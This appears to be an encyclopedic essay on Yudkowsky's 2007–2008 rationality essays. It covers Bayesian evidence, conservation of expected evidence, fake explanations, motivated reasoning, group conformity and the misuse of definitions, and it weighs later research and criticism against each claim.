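# Yudkowsky's core essays on epistemic rationality, 2007–2008

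## The essays and their Bayesian account of belief, evidence and explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, wrote several hundred short essays on human reasoning between 2006 and 2009. Most of them first ran on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, which had ties to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Readers call them the Sequences because Yudkowsky arranged about half of them in series by theme. Their main subject is epistemic rationality, which means forming beliefs that match the world, as distinct from acting effectively to achieve one's goals.

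Yudkowsky wrote in *Why I'm Blooking* that a formal paper took him four months of full-time work, yet he could write emails about as fast as he could type. In August 2007 he therefore set out to write one blog post a day as raw material for a book. He recalls in *Overcoming Bias* that he kept going until May 2009. The posts then moved to a new community site, LessWrong, whose members call themselves rationalists.

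The relevant essays fall into four groups. Map and Territory deals with truth and evidence, Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions with beliefs and explanations that predict nothing, How to Actually Change Your Mind with motivated reasoning, and A Human's Guide to Words with definitions. Map and Territory was originally a list of nine posts, but the 2015 book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* uses the name for its whole first volume, which also includes Mysterious Answers. LessWrong's list of four "core sequences" has a series on reductionism instead of A Human's Guide to Words.

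### Evidence, odds and bits

The map and territory metaphor comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American writer on language who argued in the 1930s that a map is not the territory. Yudkowsky uses the map to stand for belief and the territory to stand for reality. His parable *The Simple Truth* is about a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold in the morning and takes one out for each sheep that returns. When the bucket is empty, he can stop searching the hills. The method works because he adds or removes a pebble only when a sheep passes. If he filled the bucket by guesswork, he could learn nothing about his flock from it.

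Yudkowsky defines evidence as an event entangled, through cause and effect, with whatever one wants to know. "Entangled" means that the event would have happened differently had the facts been different. Seeing an untied shoelace is evidence that it is untied, because light travels from the lace to the eye and a tied lace would have produced a different image. Praise from a flatterer who praises every poem is not evidence about a poem's quality, because the flatterer would have praised it whether it was good or bad.

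Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Write H for a hypothesis, E for an observation, and P(H|E) for the probability of H given E. In odds form the rule is:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on H after the observation. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if H is true than if it is false. The flatterer's praise has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

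Yudkowsky's worked example is a lottery in which the player must match six numbers drawn from seventy balls. There are 131,115,985 possible combinations. Suppose a box always beeps for the winning combination and has a one-in-four chance of beeping for each losing one, so a beep has a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. If a player tried every combination, the box would beep for the winning one and for 32,778,996 losing ones. A second, independent box would multiply the odds by four again, but both boxes would still beep for about 8.2 million losing combinations.

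Multiplying long strings of ratios is awkward, so Yudkowsky counts evidence in bits, one for each doubling of the odds. Each box multiplies the odds by four, so it supplies two bits.

| Boxes | Bits | Losing tickets expected to pass | Chance that a given ticket which passes is the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32,778,996 | 1 in 32,778,997 |
| 10 | 20 | about 125 | about 1 in 126 |
| 14 | 28 | about 0.49 | about 67% |
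| 15 | 30 | about 0.12 | about 89% |
| 17 | 34 | about 0.008 | about 99.2% |

Fourteen boxes, or 28 bits, bring the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of the ticket. Seventeen boxes, or 34 bits, bring the chance of error below 1%. The row for ten boxes shows that how much evidence a belief needs depends on how many rivals it started with. A losing ticket has less than one chance in a million of passing ten boxes, so a player who stopped there would feel certain, yet about 125 losing tickets pass for every winner. (Yudkowsky rounds to a million and gets 131.)

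The 67% applies to a single ticket tested on its own. A player who tested every combination and then picked at random among those that passed all fourteen boxes would win about 79% of the time, because in most such runs no losing ticket passes. Yudkowsky also uses "bits" for two different quantities. He introduces them with an example in which learning that an outcome of probability 1/8 has occurred conveys three bits, a measure of how surprising the message is. In the lottery, bits measure a likelihood ratio, which is infinite for a perfectly reliable message. Readers reasonably complained about the mixture, although the two measures nearly agree while the hypothesis remains improbable.

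### Conservation of expected evidence

The same algebra yields the rule on which Yudkowsky leans most heavily in these essays. Before making an observation, a person can list the possible results and work out what each would do to a belief. The average of those future beliefs, weighted by how probable each result is, must equal the present belief:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

The equation holds because H is true either with E or without it. P(H) is therefore the sum of those two joint probabilities, and each term on the right-hand side is one of them written as a product.

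Suppose someone is 90% confident in a theory. If the theory is true, a certain result E has a probability of 0.95; if it is false, 0.50. The overall probability of E is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.905. Seeing E raises confidence to 0.855/0.905, about 0.945. Failing to see it lowers confidence to 0.045/0.095, about 0.474. The believer will very probably gain a little confidence, but has a 0.095 probability of losing almost half of it. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are equal, at 0.0405 each. Confident people should therefore expect most tests to support their theory, and should lower their confidence sharply when one does not.

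A test can be worth running even though the expected change in belief is zero, because a good test spreads out the beliefs a person could end up with. Someone who gives even odds that a ball is under a cup knows, before lifting the cup, that they will then assign a probability of either 0 or 1.

Yudkowsky's historical example is the witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described the courts' reasoning in 1631. The courts took an evil life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches supposedly took care to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. If the accused fled, she was guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her there. Anyone watching a single trial heard only one branch of each argument, which might have sounded reasonable, but Spee saw many trials and heard every branch. By the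 rule above, if fear raises the probability of guilt, calm must lower it, so a court cannot consistently count both as evidence of guilt.

In a similar case from 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous, because it convinced him that a fifth column, a hidden force of saboteurs, was biding its time. He would surely have counted sabotage as evidence for a fifth column too. Warren was right that a disciplined group might lie low, say with probability 0.9. But if no such group existed, the absence of sabotage would be nearly certain, so it is still slight evidence against a fifth column. Warren's argument could at most have shown that this evidence was weak.

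The rule is easy to misapply when a theory makes conditional predictions. One early reader pointed out that global warming should make Europe warmer unless it diverts the Gulf Stream, in which case Europe should cool. Warmth with a normal current and cold with a diverted one can both support the theory, since other combinations count against it. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that the extra details are observable and specified in advance. In real disputes this condition matters most, because without it an inquisitor could always say afterwards that the *manner* of the woman's fear gave her away.

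Yudkowsky also slightly overstates the rule when he says that no plan can give a person reason to expect to become more confident in a fixed proposition. A person who decides to post a comment tonight can expect to be surer tomorrow that the comment exists. The rule holds for facts that the person's choice does not affect.

"Conservation of expected evidence" is a case of a standard result in probability, the law of total expectation. When readers pressed him, Yudkowsky claimed only to have coined the phrase. Critics have since complained that philosophers teach the idea in introductory courses. They are right, but the witch trials suggest that it is worth repeating. The larger dispute over whether people should reason by probability theory at all belongs with later judgements of the essays.

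### Beliefs that predict experience

Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, and a belief that implies nothing about what anyone will observe provides none. Mysterious Answers begins with this point. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, from July 2007, Yudkowsky discusses the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, because the air vibrates. Another says no, because no brain hears anything. Yudkowsky imagines both of them walking into the forest afterward. They expect to find the tree lying in the same direction and to hear the same thing from a recorder left beside it, so they disagree about a word and not about what they will observe.

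Yudkowsky does not limit real beliefs to expectations of sensation, because beliefs about things no one senses directly can help predict what someone will sense. In his example, someone drops a bowling ball from a roof beside a large clock and asks on which tick the crash will come. To answer, one needs to believe that gravity accelerates the ball at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres tall. Nobody senses either fact directly. Together they give a fall of √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or just under five seconds, so if the second hand stood at 12 when the ball dropped, it should stand at 1 when the crash comes.

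Yudkowsky calls a belief "floating" if it does not tell the person who holds it what to expect. One of his examples is phlogiston, the substance that early chemists said caused fire. In his account, they adjusted the link between phlogiston and flame after each observation and never used it to predict what a fire would do. His other example is an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, whom a professor of English calls "post-utopian" ("retropositional" in current copies of the essay). The student learns which other jargon goes with the label and can pass the quiz without knowing what to expect from the books. Yudkowsky proposes testing a belief by asking which experiences it forbids.

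Readers have often taken this for verificationism, the doctrine that made logical positivism notorious. In *Logical positivism*, the philosopher of science John Norton says the original version, the most extreme of the Vienna Circle's views, held that a proposition has meaning only if it directly expresses experiences or follows from them. Much ordinary talk is meaningless by that standard, and Norton notes that Rudolf Carnap, a central figure in the movement, had backed away from it within a decade.

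Yudkowsky already makes this denial in the 2007 essay, where he says that the atoms in a brick exist although nobody sees them. He argued the point at length in August 2008, in "No Logical Positivist I". One of his examples is the claim that a chocolate cake formed at the centre of the Sun, lasted a moment and dissolved without trace. No one can test this claim, but it is still intelligible, and it is almost certainly false because well-supported general beliefs about the Sun imply hydrogen and helium there instead. He reasons in the same way about a photon that the expansion of the universe has carried beyond all possible contact. The equations that describe every other photon imply that this one travels on, and saying that it vanishes would add a law to physics for no reason.

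*This Territory Does Not Exist*, a LessWrong post defending strong verificationism, responds directly to the argument. It claims that the words "the photon really exists" add nothing to any prediction and so mean nothing, not that the photon vanishes. On this view, equations are part of the map, and the simplicity of a map shows nothing about a territory. The position is consistent and hard to refute on its own terms, but it creates a problem for ethics. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be worth sending a ship to found a colony so distant that no message could ever return. Most people would say that it matters whether the colonists live happily or blink out of existence on the way. The post concedes that altruism is hard to ground on the verificationist view, and that the same difficulty arises over the inner life of a neighbour.

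Another objection is that Yudkowsky misunderstood the positivists. Many of them counted a statement as meaningful if it was built logically from verifiable parts, a standard that the claim about a cake in the Sun easily meets. Moritz Schlick, in the selection that Fieser (2008) reprints in *Logical Positivism*, required only that verification be logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *A defense of logical positivism (yes, really)* (2013), compared the positivists' two classes of meaningful statement, empirical claims and tautologies, with a later LessWrong series that sorts meaning into causal reference and logical validity. The two schemes are closely alike. Yudkowsky is nearer to the movement's moderates than his title implies, though he is not a verificationist of the early Vienna kind. He differs from the moderates in holding that when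 two theories make identical predictions, the simpler one is more probably *true*, not merely more convenient.

### Belief in belief

Some people assert things that their own expectations contradict. In *Belief in Belief*, Yudkowsky borrows the astronomer Carl Sagan's parable of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible; when they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it is inaudible; and when they propose throwing flour into the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. Sagan used the story to show how a claim can escape testing. Yudkowsky points out that the man knows before each test exactly which result he will have to excuse, so some part of his mind must hold an accurate picture of an empty garage. On this account, the man believes only that he *ought* to believe in the dragon. Yudkowsky calls this belief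 in belief, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Philosophers have debated a related question. *Believing in Shmeliefs* (Levy 2024) examines the proposal that people who profess bizarre things have mistaken their own imaginings for beliefs. Levy accepts this only in some cases. He argues that other reports are insincere, and that much of the supposed evidence concerns what people believe more than the attitude they take to it. Odd claims can have several causes, and the dragon story illustrates one of them.

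The most searching alternative comes from within the rationalist community, in Anna Salamon's *Believing In* (2024). Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, once asked volunteers at a test session to write down something they believed. She wanted predictions, but they wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". At the time she took this as a sign of how few people knew what beliefs were for. She no longer thinks so. She argues that predictions are like bets on outcomes that the bettor does not affect, while believing *in* something is more like backing a project that needs backers. The believer commits resources to it and expects the commitment to be worthwhile.

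Predicting something and "believing in" it therefore follow different norms. The probability of snow doesn't depend on whether snow would be pleasant, but the good a bakery would do is an excellent reason to believe in it. Salamon may "believe in" finishing a difficult email within three hours, because that target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, while predicting that it will take longer. She also offers a test to separate this from deceit. A chief executive's rousing talk should still move the staff if they could see the reasoning behind it, whereas a lie stops working once people can see the reasoning behind it.

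Salamon's account fills a gap. Someone who says "I believe in honesty" isn't making a prediction, so it would be obtuse to ask what the sentence forbids. Her account does little to explain the man who claims there is a dragon in his garage and then dodges each test of the claim. She is least sure of it when applied to claims about what exists, such as "I believe in atoms" or "I believe in God". *Little Echo*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, compares her view with Yudkowsky's maxim "Beliefs are for being true. Use them for nothing else." and agrees with her that people use one word for two things. Anyone who accepts that distinction can apply the maxim to predictions and call the rest commitment.

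### Explanations that fit any outcome

Explanations, like beliefs, can be disconnected from what people expect to observe. Yudkowsky tells of a physics teacher who shows her students a metal plate standing next to a hot radiator. They touch it and find the side near the radiator cool and the far side warm. Asked why, some suggest "heat conduction". In fact, the teacher turned the plate around just before they came in. The students would have said "heat conduction" just as confidently if the near side had been warm. As the students used it, the phrase made neither outcome more probable than the other, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and they had explained nothing. Yudkowsky calls this a fake explanation. A physicist who could calculate heat conduction would have said that the near side *should not* be cooler, and looked for a trick.

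Because phlogiston is easy to laugh at, Yudkowsky chose a fashionable target in "The Futility of Emergence". Writers on complex systems often say that intelligence, or life, is an emergent phenomenon, one that arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. He accepted "arises from" when a specific model followed, but objected to stopping there. Deleting "emergent" from "human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" leaves the sentence's predictions unchanged, and replacing it with "magical" explains just as little about how neurons produce a mind. Since nearly everything larger than a fundamental particle arises from smaller parts, the label hardly excludes anything.

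Defenders of the concept have a good answer, though to a slightly different charge. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined *weak emergence*. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts, but only by simulating them step by step. The standard examples come from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. The only way to learn whether some starting patterns will grow for ever is to run them. This definition excludes some features, such as the total mass of a pile of bricks, which can be found by simple addition. A claim of weak emergence can also be refuted by finding a shortcut formula for the pattern. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore too hard on the word, but about right to criticize the habit of using it as an explanation. Calling intelligence weakly emergent means that no shortcut exists,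 which may be true and worth knowing, but it doesn't explain how intelligence works.

People have to ask what an explanation could *not* explain to catch a fake one, and they seem not to do this readily. Yudkowsky's evidence is an experiment that the British psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. They could propose other triples, and he would say whether each one fitted. They were to announce the rule when they felt confident of it. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time, and announced the guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six of the 29 got it right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything.

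Positive bias is Yudkowsky's name for people's tendency to test cases where their hypothesis predicts a "yes" and neglect those where it predicts a "no". He distinguishes it from confirmation bias because the students had no stake in their guesses. In Bayesian terms, testing 8, 10, 12 gave no evidence for one rule over the other, because both rules made a "yes" certain. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished them immediately.

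The result has held up well in later versions of the task, but psychologists now interpret it differently. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that Wason's rule was so broad that it covered nearly every guess a student was likely to make, so positive tests of those guesses could never fail. When the true rule is narrower than the guess, testing positive cases exposes the error quickly, and it is often the most efficient way to search for rare properties. Framing matters too. When Ryan Tweney and colleagues asked people in 1980 to find two complementary rules instead of one rule and its exceptions, about 60% succeeded at the first attempt. Wason's students were using a method that works well in many settings, but his task was built to defeat it. These findings are consistent with Yudkowsky's advice to test what a hypothesis forbids, but not with the suggestion that positive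 testing is a defect in itself.

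## Motivated reasoning and how to change one's mind

Most of the essays in *How to Actually Change Your Mind* are about people who want a particular answer and weigh or seek evidence so as to reach it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Wason's students, by contrast, had no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### The hired arguer

In "The Bottom Line", Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Various signs offer evidence of which one, such as a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and box B's owner outbids box A's. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A.

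The written conclusion is evidence of who bid more. If the signs had been different, the arguer would have changed the argument above the conclusion and kept the conclusion itself. Across many such auctions, some fixed share of the boxes praised in this way hold a diamond, and nothing the arguers write can change that share. A curious inquirer first lists the signs on both boxes, then calculates, and only then writes at the bottom that B has, say, an 85% chance of holding the diamond. She would have written a different number if the signs had been different, so her conclusion is evidence about the diamond.

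Yudkowsky means this as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver who hears the brakes squeal and dreads the repair bill may look for reasons why the car is fine. The driver's chance of a crash depends on the rule that picked this conclusion, "never repair anything expensive", however good the reasons sound.

He also warns against using the point to dismiss opponents. He calls "You're just a clever arguer" a fully general counterargument, because it works equally well against any claim, true or false. It also matters little whether someone began with a conclusion in mind. Mathematicians usually know which theorem they hope to prove, and this does no harm as long as they would give up the theorem if the proof failed.

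### Filtered evidence

An arguer who may not lie to a buyer can still choose which true signs to mention. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky says the buyer should update on the fact that this arguer chose to report a sign, and not on the sign alone. He compares this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks door 1 of three and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant did not pick, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hold the prize. If the host opens a door only when the first pick was right, the contestant should stay.

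The size of the correction is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the boxes are at first equally likely to hold the diamond, and each of ten independent signs points to box B with probability 0.6 if B holds it and 0.4 if it does not. The seller of B knows all ten signs. If at least three point to B, he names three of those at random. Otherwise he says nothing.

If the seller names three signs that favour B, a naive buyer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 three times and gets 3.375 to 1, or 77%. But the buyer should ask how easily the seller could have found three. The probability that at least three signs favour B is 0.988 if B holds the diamond and 0.833 if it is empty, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.19 and the buyer should be about 54% confident. It doesn't matter which three signs the seller names, because under either hypothesis he is equally likely to name any trio.

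| Favourable signs the seller must name | Naive buyer | Buyer who allows for selection | If the seller stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50.1% | 2% |
| 3 | 77% | 54% | 7% |
| 5 | 88% | 69% | 21% |
| 7 | 94% | 87% | 40% |

The table helps answer an objection by the blogger dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*. dkl9 points out that convincing arguments are hard to make for many false claims, so a convincing argument is some evidence that the claim is true. This is correct, and the strength of the evidence depends on how hard the argument was to make. A seller with an empty box can name three favourable signs five times in six, but seven only about one time in eighteen. If there were a hundred signs to choose from, naming three would give the buyer practically no evidence. The objection does not refute "The Bottom Line", though, because Yudkowsky's claim there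 is about the conclusion on the sheet, and he accepts that the blue stamp is still evidence.

Replying to a reader, Yudkowsky considered a seller who names every favourable sign he has. The buyer's confidence should rise slowly as the seller talks and fall sharply when he says "therefore". In the ten-sign case, it should be 54% after the third sign. If the seller then stops, it should drop to 16%, because the other seven signs must have been unfavourable.

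The correction matters most to someone hearing one side of a question for the first time. People who have argued about a subject for years usually know their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to assume that an opponent is hiding more evidence for that side.

### Whether anything is certain

People can also protect a belief by treating it as certain. A belief with probability 1 has infinite odds, and by Bayes' rule no finite likelihood ratio can reduce them. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky proposes to do without probabilities of 0 and 1. He prefers to measure belief by the logarithm of the odds, as the physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended. On this scale, moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.006 bits of evidence, while moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 3.3 bits. Certainty is infinitely far away, even though 0.99999 is only 0.00001 short of 1, so nobody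 who starts out unsure can reach it on finite evidence.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is right, but it does not prove his claim that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. blakestacey, a scathing critic on a web forum, asks what probability Yudkowsky would give to "E or not-E", and adds that Jaynes himself used 1 as a probability. Standard probability theory requires the probabilities of all the possibilities to sum to 1, and so does the derivation of conservation of expected evidence. Yudkowsky admits that his proposal would require re-deriving some theorems. He replies that a real die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. But the statement "the die shows a number from 1 to 6, or it does not" is true in those cases too.

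Yudkowsky has a better case about human confidence in logical truths. de Blanc (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, quotes him as doubting that anyone could be 99.99% sure that 53 is prime, because a person who made 10,000 such independent statements would get more than one wrong. The number 51 looks just as prime, but it is 3 × 17. An ideal reasoner who saw every logical consequence would give "53 is prime" a probability of 1, but a person who might have made a mistake in the division should not. Statisticians already advise against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 to empirical claims, a principle called Cromwell's rule, and they exempt logical truths. Extending the rule to logical truths, as Yudkowsky does, is sensible advice for fallible people, but the mathematics doesn't need to change.

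### Whether knowledge makes the bias worse

In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, Yudkowsky relies on a study of American students for experimental evidence of motivated reasoning. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 participants. The students first gave their views on either gun control or affirmative action. They then chose eight arguments to read from 16 that were hidden on a screen and labelled by source. On the other issue, they rated four arguments for and four against. The instructions repeatedly told them to be fair.

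Students with strong views, and those who did best on a quiz about politics, generally rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent a quarter to a half longer on opposing arguments, and when students were asked to list their thoughts on those arguments, they mostly listed objections. When they could choose their sources, the knowledgeable students picked ones on their own side 70–75% of the time. The typical well-informed opponent of gun control read six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

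After rating the arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third also held views that were 27% more extreme on average, though that figure comes from only 44 students. Those with weak views did not polarise, and those who knew little about politics mostly did not either. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy for the more charitable view that people who have thought hard about an issue are right to be suspicious of a new argument against their position, especially one from a political opponent.

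The quiz tested knowledge of facts such as the majority Congress needs to override a veto. Yudkowsky extends the result to people who know about biases, which goes beyond the data, and his evidence is anecdotal. He once told his mother that experts who claim 99% confidence are right only about 70% of the time, and hastily added that she should apply this to herself too. She was delighted and said she would use it all the time. He now mentions overconfidence only after warning an audience about motivated scepticism.

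Later experiments support part of the original study, but the hardening of attitudes has the least support. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no hardening in three large survey experiments, but critics could say that the participants did not care enough about the issues. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, therefore asked people to name an issue that mattered deeply to them and had a language model, GPT-3, write arguments tailored to it. In their first experiment, with 1,782 usable responses, people disparaged 25% of the arguments when all of them were hostile to their view and 9% when all were friendly. Their attitudes did not harden, but their certainty had averaged 97 out of 100 at the start, so later experiments used scales that left more room for a rise. Even then, attitudes hardened only when the arguments were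 vitriolic.

The claim that able people are more biased is also in doubt. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that people who were good with numbers lost their advantage when a table of data contradicted their politics. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their side, but numerical skill helped equally whether or not it did. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults and found Kahan's effect when they classified people by prior attitude but not by political identity. Skill with numbers is not the same as political knowledge, so neither result directly contradicts Taber and Lodge. Still, the evidence that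 people favour arguments for their own side is much stronger than the evidence that cleverness makes this bias worse.

### What groups add

Belonging to a group gives people further reasons to want a particular answer. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky writes that people in political disputes treat arguments as soldiers. They feel bound to support every argument for their side, because criticising one looks like treachery. He therefore advises teachers of reasoning to avoid current politics in their examples. One well-known puzzle in artificial intelligence is whether Richard Nixon, as a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. Yudkowsky complains that this example can only distract Republican readers from the logic. In a companion essay he adds that a policy with many consequences will usually have drawbacks as well as benefits, so someone who sees only benefits has probably stopped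 looking for the drawbacks.

Enthusiasm can distort judgement even when there is no opposing side. People who like one thing about a person or an idea tend to credit it with other virtues, which psychologists call the halo effect. Yudkowsky describes how this can reinforce itself in what he calls an affective death spiral. Someone who admires a theory finds a new claim in its favour plausible, accepting that claim increases the admiration, and the next claim seems more plausible still. He likens the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each accepted claim leads to an average of 0.5 further claims, the process stops at about two claims in total. At 0.9 it stops at about ten, and at 1 or more it may never stop. A group that rewards praise and punishes criticism raises that average.

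To counter enthusiasm for a grand idea, Yudkowsky recommends splitting it into separate claims and asking for evidence for each. He advises against looking for faults just to dampen the enthusiasm, because that would also mean choosing a conclusion before weighing the evidence.

Groups can also grow more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Yudkowsky calls this evaporative cooling, after the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. When events embarrass a group, the doubters leave first and no longer restrain the rest. If ten members have convictions of strength 1 to 10, the average rises from 5.5 to 7.5 when the four least convinced leave. Yudkowsky applied the idea to *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger and colleagues about a flying-saucer group whose members supposedly became more fervent after a predicted flood did not come. But in 2025 Thomas Kelly,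 working from newly opened archives, reported that the group had broken up and its leader had recanted. The arithmetic still holds, but the idea needs a different example.

The best evidence of group pressure comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked a student to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several people secretly working for Asch had given the same wrong answer. According to The Psychologist, people judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 76% of Asch's subjects went along with the group at least once in 12 such trials. On average, his 123 subjects gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

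Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. When they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%. They also asked five political questions. 72% of subjects said that trade unions should have more power when the rest of the group said so, compared with 29% when the group said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This compares subjects who were pushed in opposite directions, so the shift from what people would have said alone is presumably smaller.

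In *Asch's Conformity Experiment*, Yudkowsky asks whether the subjects were being irrational. Other people's judgements are evidence, and someone who knew that three honest observers saw a different match should take them seriously. But the results fit this explanation poorly. Conformity stops rising after about three confederates, although fifteen witnesses should be more persuasive than three. This point is weaker than it looks, since a sensible subject might suspect that the later speakers were copying the earlier ones. A single dissenter cuts conformity to 5–10%, even if the dissenter gives a different wrong answer. People also conform less when the group can't see their answers, which is the most telling finding because privacy doesn't change the evidence. Most subjects also told Asch that they had not believed what they said.

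In *Lonely Dissent*, Yudkowsky says that he has to guard against dissenting too easily, and that ignoring other people's reasons is as bad as being afraid to contradict them.

### Remedies

Yudkowsky's first remedy applies before a person has an answer. People have often already decided when they think they are still deliberating. He cites an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who asked 24 people choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, they were 66% confident in the job they rated more likely, yet all but one of them took it.

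He therefore recommends the psychologist Norman Maier's rule that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone proposes a solution. Maier had groups act out a dispute among three workers of unequal skill who rotated between three jobs. An efficiency expert said that fixed jobs would raise output by 20%, but the ablest worker would be bored. Groups that weren't given the rule immediately began arguing about productivity versus boredom. Groups that were given it were much more likely to find that the two abler workers could swap jobs while the third kept the easiest, which raised output by 19%.

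A second remedy, for people who are afraid of an answer, is what Yudkowsky calls leaving a line of retreat, after Sun Tzu's advice to give a surrounded enemy a way out. Before asking how probable the unwelcome claim is, the person imagines that it is true and plans what to do about it, which makes a bad answer less frightening. The driver with squealing brakes might work out how to pay a mechanic, or how to get to work by bus, before deciding whether the brakes are worn.

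"Crisis of Faith", from October 2008, combines these methods into a procedure for beliefs that ordinary doubt no longer affects. Yudkowsky reserves it for a belief that someone has held for years, has invested in and cares about, and for which they know all the stock arguments and replies, though meeting these conditions doesn't show that the belief is false.

A person questioning a belief sets aside several uninterrupted hours and begins by imagining life without it. They then try to recover real curiosity, which can be helped by a formula Yudkowsky names after the logician Alfred Tarski: if the box contains a diamond, I want to believe that it does; if it does not, I want to believe that it doesn't. Next they look for the objections that are most painful to think about, rather than those they have often answered. They ask where the belief came from and whether they would adopt it if they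 first encountered it today. The aim is a doubt strong enough to destroy the belief if, and only if, it is false. The outcome must be open because, by conservation of expected evidence, anyone who is sure of losing the belief should have given it up already.

Yudkowsky offers the procedure as advice and reports no test of it. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a reason to doubt that it suits human minds. In a 2011 paper and their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, they argue that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. On this view, reasoning is working as it should when people easily find arguments for their own side, because they need those arguments to persuade others. People examine their own arguments much less carefully than other people's because they can leave the criticism to their opponents. In a 2016 experiment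 by Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, some participants judged their own earlier arguments, presented as someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the arguments.

Mercier and Sperber also cite another of Wason's puzzles, the selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of individuals got a puzzle of this kind right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six that discussed it.

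If Mercier and Sperber are right, a person thinking alone is badly placed to find the flaws in a cherished belief and would do better to talk to an intelligent friend who disagrees. This advice does not depend on their evolutionary account, which is hard to test, but it does depend on real disagreement. When everyone in a discussion starts on the same side, as in groups that have lost their doubters, they give one another more arguments for it. A line of retreat may still help in a conversation with someone who disagrees, because people who cannot bear to lose an argument will not benefit from hearing a good one.

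Yudkowsky comes close to this view when he discusses the courts. He says that if the owner of each box hires an arguer, a buyer is almost as well off as with one curious inquirer, but that this works because there are only two boxes. Many questions have more than two possible answers, and there may be nobody to argue for the right one.

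## How words carry inferences and when definitions mislead

Some arguments last because each side uses a word differently, or because both sides think that agreeing on its definition would settle a question of fact. Yudkowsky addressed these arguments in early 2008 in *A Human's Guide to Words*, starting with what happens when a person names something.

In *Words as Hidden Inferences*, someone reaches into a sealed barrel and pulls out 11 eggs, all blue, and 8 cubes, all red. The next object feels like an egg, so blue is the sensible guess, though a sample of 19 objects proves little. If every proportion of blue eggs was equally likely at the start, the chance that this one is blue is 12/13, or 92%. The person knows that this is a guess. But once they call the eggs "bleggs" and the cubes "rubes", they may think "a blegg" when they touch the next egg, and expect it to be blue without noticing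 that they are guessing.

Yudkowsky therefore rejects the saying that you can define a word any way you like. It would be true if people never inferred more from a word than its definition states. Aristotle's followers said that all humans are mortal by definition, so strictly they could not have called Socrates human until he died. They called him human anyway, because he looked and talked like one, and then inferred that hemlock would kill him. That inference rests on experience of other humans, and no definition can guarantee it.

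### Clusters in thingspace

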